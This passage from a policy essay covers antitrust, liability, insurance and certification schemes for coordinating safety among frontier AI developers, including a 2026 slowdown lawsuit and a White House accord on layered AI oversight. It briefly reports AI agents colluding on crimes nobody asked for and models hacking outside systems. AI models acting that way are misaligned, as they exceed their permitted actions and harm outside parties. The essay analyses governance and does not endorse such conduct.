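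Because dirtier firms joined, a simple comparison with non-members could make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used the pollution records of a company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. They estimated that the programme raised members' toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

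The same two economists got a quite different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. One possible explanation is that an explosion can wreck a company's own plant and embarrass the whole industry, while a little more pollution usually does neither. If so, self-regulation may be more promising for AI catastrophes than the pollution studies suggest. However, both estimates depend on the same method of correcting for which companies joined, and the explanation came after the results.

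Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, but less so after the programme began. However, a weak code that reassures investors can remove some of the pressure to create strict inspection. Reactor owners created a strict inspector after Three Mile Island because they knew that one company's accident could ruin them all.

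The schemes with better records gave members more to lose. Reactor owners who failed inspections risked losing insurance they needed to operate, and a shipowner without a club would struggle to find ports that would admit its ships. Outsiders also checked what members did. Responsible Care had neither feature at first, though the association began to require outside certification in the 2000s, after the years these pollution studies cover.

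### When cooperation on safety looks like a cartel

Developers who tried to build a stricter scheme would run into antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. As Lawfare explains, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

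Safety might not count as a benefit under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped American engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the Court ruled that Congress had chosen competition and a profession could not override that choice. AI developers who argued that competition was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

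*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, the 2025 analysis by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead, lists the main concerns as restrictions on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive business information. Applied to the arrangements in earlier sections, they give roughly this ranking:

| What developers do | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each slows down alone because it fears paying damages | Very low | They have agreed on nothing |
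| They tell each other about escaped agents and failed safeguards | Fairly low | The information has little to do with prices or products |
| They write a testing standard that any developer can meet | Moderate | It may raise a small rival's costs |
| They share release dates or plans for training | High | Each can compete less hard once it knows what the others will do |
| Their mutual refuses cover to a rival that needs it to operate | High | It may amount to a boycott |
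| They agree to delay training or releases | Highest | It directly limits what they sell |

A company that slows down because liability for an accident would cost it too much needs no agreement with its rivals, an advantage that supporters of liability rarely mention. An independent insurer that sets the same conditions for every customer is also safer than a mutual owned by competitors, provided they don't use the insurer to pass messages to each other.

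Anyone overcharged because of an illegal agreement between competitors can claim triple damages. A developer may therefore owe much more for agreeing to slow down than for harming people in a careless experiment.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 partly exempts "the business of insurance" from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, which helps insurers pool records of past claims and draft common policies. To decide whether a practice qualifies, courts ask whether it spreads risk and whether it is part of the relationship between insurer and customer. An AI mutual could probably rely on the exemption to collect accident reports and calculate premiums, but a promise between its members to postpone their next models would be much harder to describe as insurance.

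The exemption doesn't cover boycotts either. In 1993 the Supreme Court let several states pursue claims that insurers and reinsurers had used a boycott to force changes in standard liability policies, including the removal of some pollution cover. A mutual that turned away a competitor could face a similar claim, which is another reason to let the competitor appeal to someone outside the mutual.

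Felstead proposes that Congress protect safety cooperation with laws modelled on those for information sharing and joint research, and that regulators publish clearer guidance. One such law is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts applying it judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by the rule of reason, and groups that notify the government in advance face ordinary rather than triple damages. The same protection would not suit every kind of cooperation Felstead covers, which ranges from testing each other's models and reporting near misses to sharing computing power and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold.

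Lawyers disagree about how much developers need new laws. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than people assume. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. But the International Center for Law & Economics argues that the damage is hard to see because legal uncertainty leads companies to drop projects before they start. The government added to that uncertainty in 2024 by withdrawing its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

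An agreed pause is the hardest case because it might do the most good but also looks the most like a cartel. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner." This offer makes sense in the two-firm game, where a careful firm does well only if its rival is careful too, but a suspicious lawyer would see it as an invitation to restrict output together.

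### The attempt to slow down in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown agents working together on crimes nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

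The plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei thought some forms of the second step would need government support for legal reasons.

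Fudenberg and Koh write that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea of pacing. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued almost as quickly over an alleged agreement to slow down. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, now the name of Musk's AI company. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged victims are people who pay for AI subscriptions.

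Similar public statements by several executives don't prove that they agreed to anything, so the consumers may well lose. But developers can see from the case that they can be sued just for discussing a slowdown.

The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the leaders want to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had already warned AI companies in April about sharing information and collaborating (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

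The critics have a point, even if the developers are sincere. The common rule in Gan's model sets the pace that maximizes developers' joint payoff, without counting what customers lose from slower progress or what the public loses in a catastrophe. Developers who set the pace themselves might therefore choose one that is too slow for customers, too fast for safety, or both. This is a good reason to have a public body approve any limit on speed, but a weaker reason to stop developers from warning each other about failed safeguards.

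On September 29, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

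Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". On the same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make its AI more independent, and the New York Times reported that the company's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

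The accord is stronger than the early Responsible Care program in one respect, because it asks for outside auditors. But it sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Its signatories will meet regularly to write safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns.

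Anthropic went further alone. It delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This was a real sacrifice, because rivals are a few months apart. Yet in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated from a model that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Other developers kept going, and Anthropic continued its smaller experiments. The delay may still be useful if it makes Anthropic's next model safer.

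Amodei hopes that such steps will spread through what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to spread practices that are fairly easy for companies to adopt, because good researchers are scarce and valuable. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to build AI by staying near the front, and that its own standards are still far too low for copying them to make up for this.

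### What a promise with money behind it would need

None of these steps required a company to put up money it would lose if it broke its word. Anthropic gave up time, but could have restarted training at any point without owing anyone anything. The accord contains no deposit, fine or insurance requirement.

In the two-firm game, if nobody pays for harm, a firm gains 25 by hurrying, whatever its rival does. If each firm put down a deposit of just over 25 and forfeited it when caught hurrying, both would be careful, provided inspectors caught every firm that hurried. If inspectors caught a hurrying firm only half the time, the deposit would have to exceed 50. With a prize of $100 billion, these deposits would be just over $25 billion and $50 billion.

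Liability greatly reduces the deposit needed to secure the promise. If each firm already had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would gain from hurrying only against a fast rival, and then only by $3 billion. A deposit of just over $3 billion would therefore make care the better choice in every case. Anthropic's $131 billion would easily cover that.

The evaluators Anthropic has invited in could supply the evidence that a developer should forfeit its deposit. They would have to see work in progress, because Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. If developers set up the deposits among themselves, they would be agreeing to limit output and penalize competing, so the arrangement would be much safer legally if a statute required it.

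### Letting private bodies certify developers

Some American lawmakers have proposed that the state decide what level of safety it wants and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, which would compete to check whether developers reach it. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials and can update their standards faster. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, helped develop the idea.

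Weil's July essay in AI Frontiers describes how far it has got:

- California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. It failed in the 2026 session.
- Connecticut has passed a law that creates a trial with up to five organisations. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't protect it completely.
- Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.
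- The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk.

In the two-firm game, legal protection can help or do great damage, depending on who gets it. Suppose a certified winner pays nothing for harm, while an uncertified one pays for all of it. If only careful firms can get certificates, mutual care is stable, because each careful firm expects 50 and a fast firm facing a careful one expects 39. If fast firms can get them too, that 39 rises to 75 and the race returns in full. Mutual care stops being stable once a fast firm has about a 31% chance of getting a certificate, so a certifier that caught two out of three fast firms would fall slightly short of preventing the race.

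Weil thinks certifiers would be too lenient because the developers would choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could choose the credit-rating agency that gave them the best rating. Developers could choose certifiers the same way, and competition between certifiers would then lower standards. Weil and Arnold object to safe harbors because companies would do only what the law spells out, and that objection applies to certification too.

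Supporters of private certification answer that the government could revoke a lenient certifier's licence. Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the certifiers, and that the scheme exists because they lack it. Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers now pay to test their products. Weil notes that it earned its authority while it still answered to insurers, and that an unsafe toaster usually hurts the people who bought it. An AI system, by contrast, may harm people who never bought it.

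An experiment in India supports the objection but suggests another remedy. Factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and have some of their measurements rechecked. The auditors became much more honest, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking would be less reliable for AI, because judging whether a model is safe is far harder than checking a smokestack. But governments could assign evaluators to AI developers and pay them from a common fund without knowing much about AI.

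Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying, because an insurer loses money if it clears a dangerous company. Officials would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil concedes that this doesn't work for the most extreme disasters, because an insurer that would be bankrupted by one has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For those risks, Weil would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some direct public oversight.

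### Whether private schemes keep governments away

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said after the White House accord that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Critics of self-regulation fear this kind of response, in which a modest private scheme gives politicians an excuse not to pass a stronger law.

Whether that leaves the public worse off depends on how likely the law was. Suppose a law would remove 80% of some danger and has an even chance of passing, so it removes 40% on average. A private scheme would remove 30% for certain but make the law less likely. If the law's chance falls to 30%, the average reduction rises to 45% and the public is better off with the scheme. If it falls to 10%, the average drops to 35% and the public is worse off. The scheme is worth having as long as the law keeps at least a 20% chance.

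Voluntary arrangements in other industries have a mixed record. Oil companies created a compensation scheme for tanker spills partly to discourage national laws, but treaties replaced it anyway. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that toxic releases fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups, where companies had more reason to expect new laws. This suggests that companies regulate themselves partly because they fear regulation, so their effort may fade if signing an agreement removes that threat.

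Compulsory insurance is less open to this objection than a voluntary accord, because the law requires it. Trout, who favours it, doesn't compare it in detail with licensing or direct government supervision. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. That is a negligence standard, which is less demanding than the strict liability that Weil and Trout favour.

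The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Gan points out that legislation would make the four layers binding but would still let each developer go as fast as it liked.
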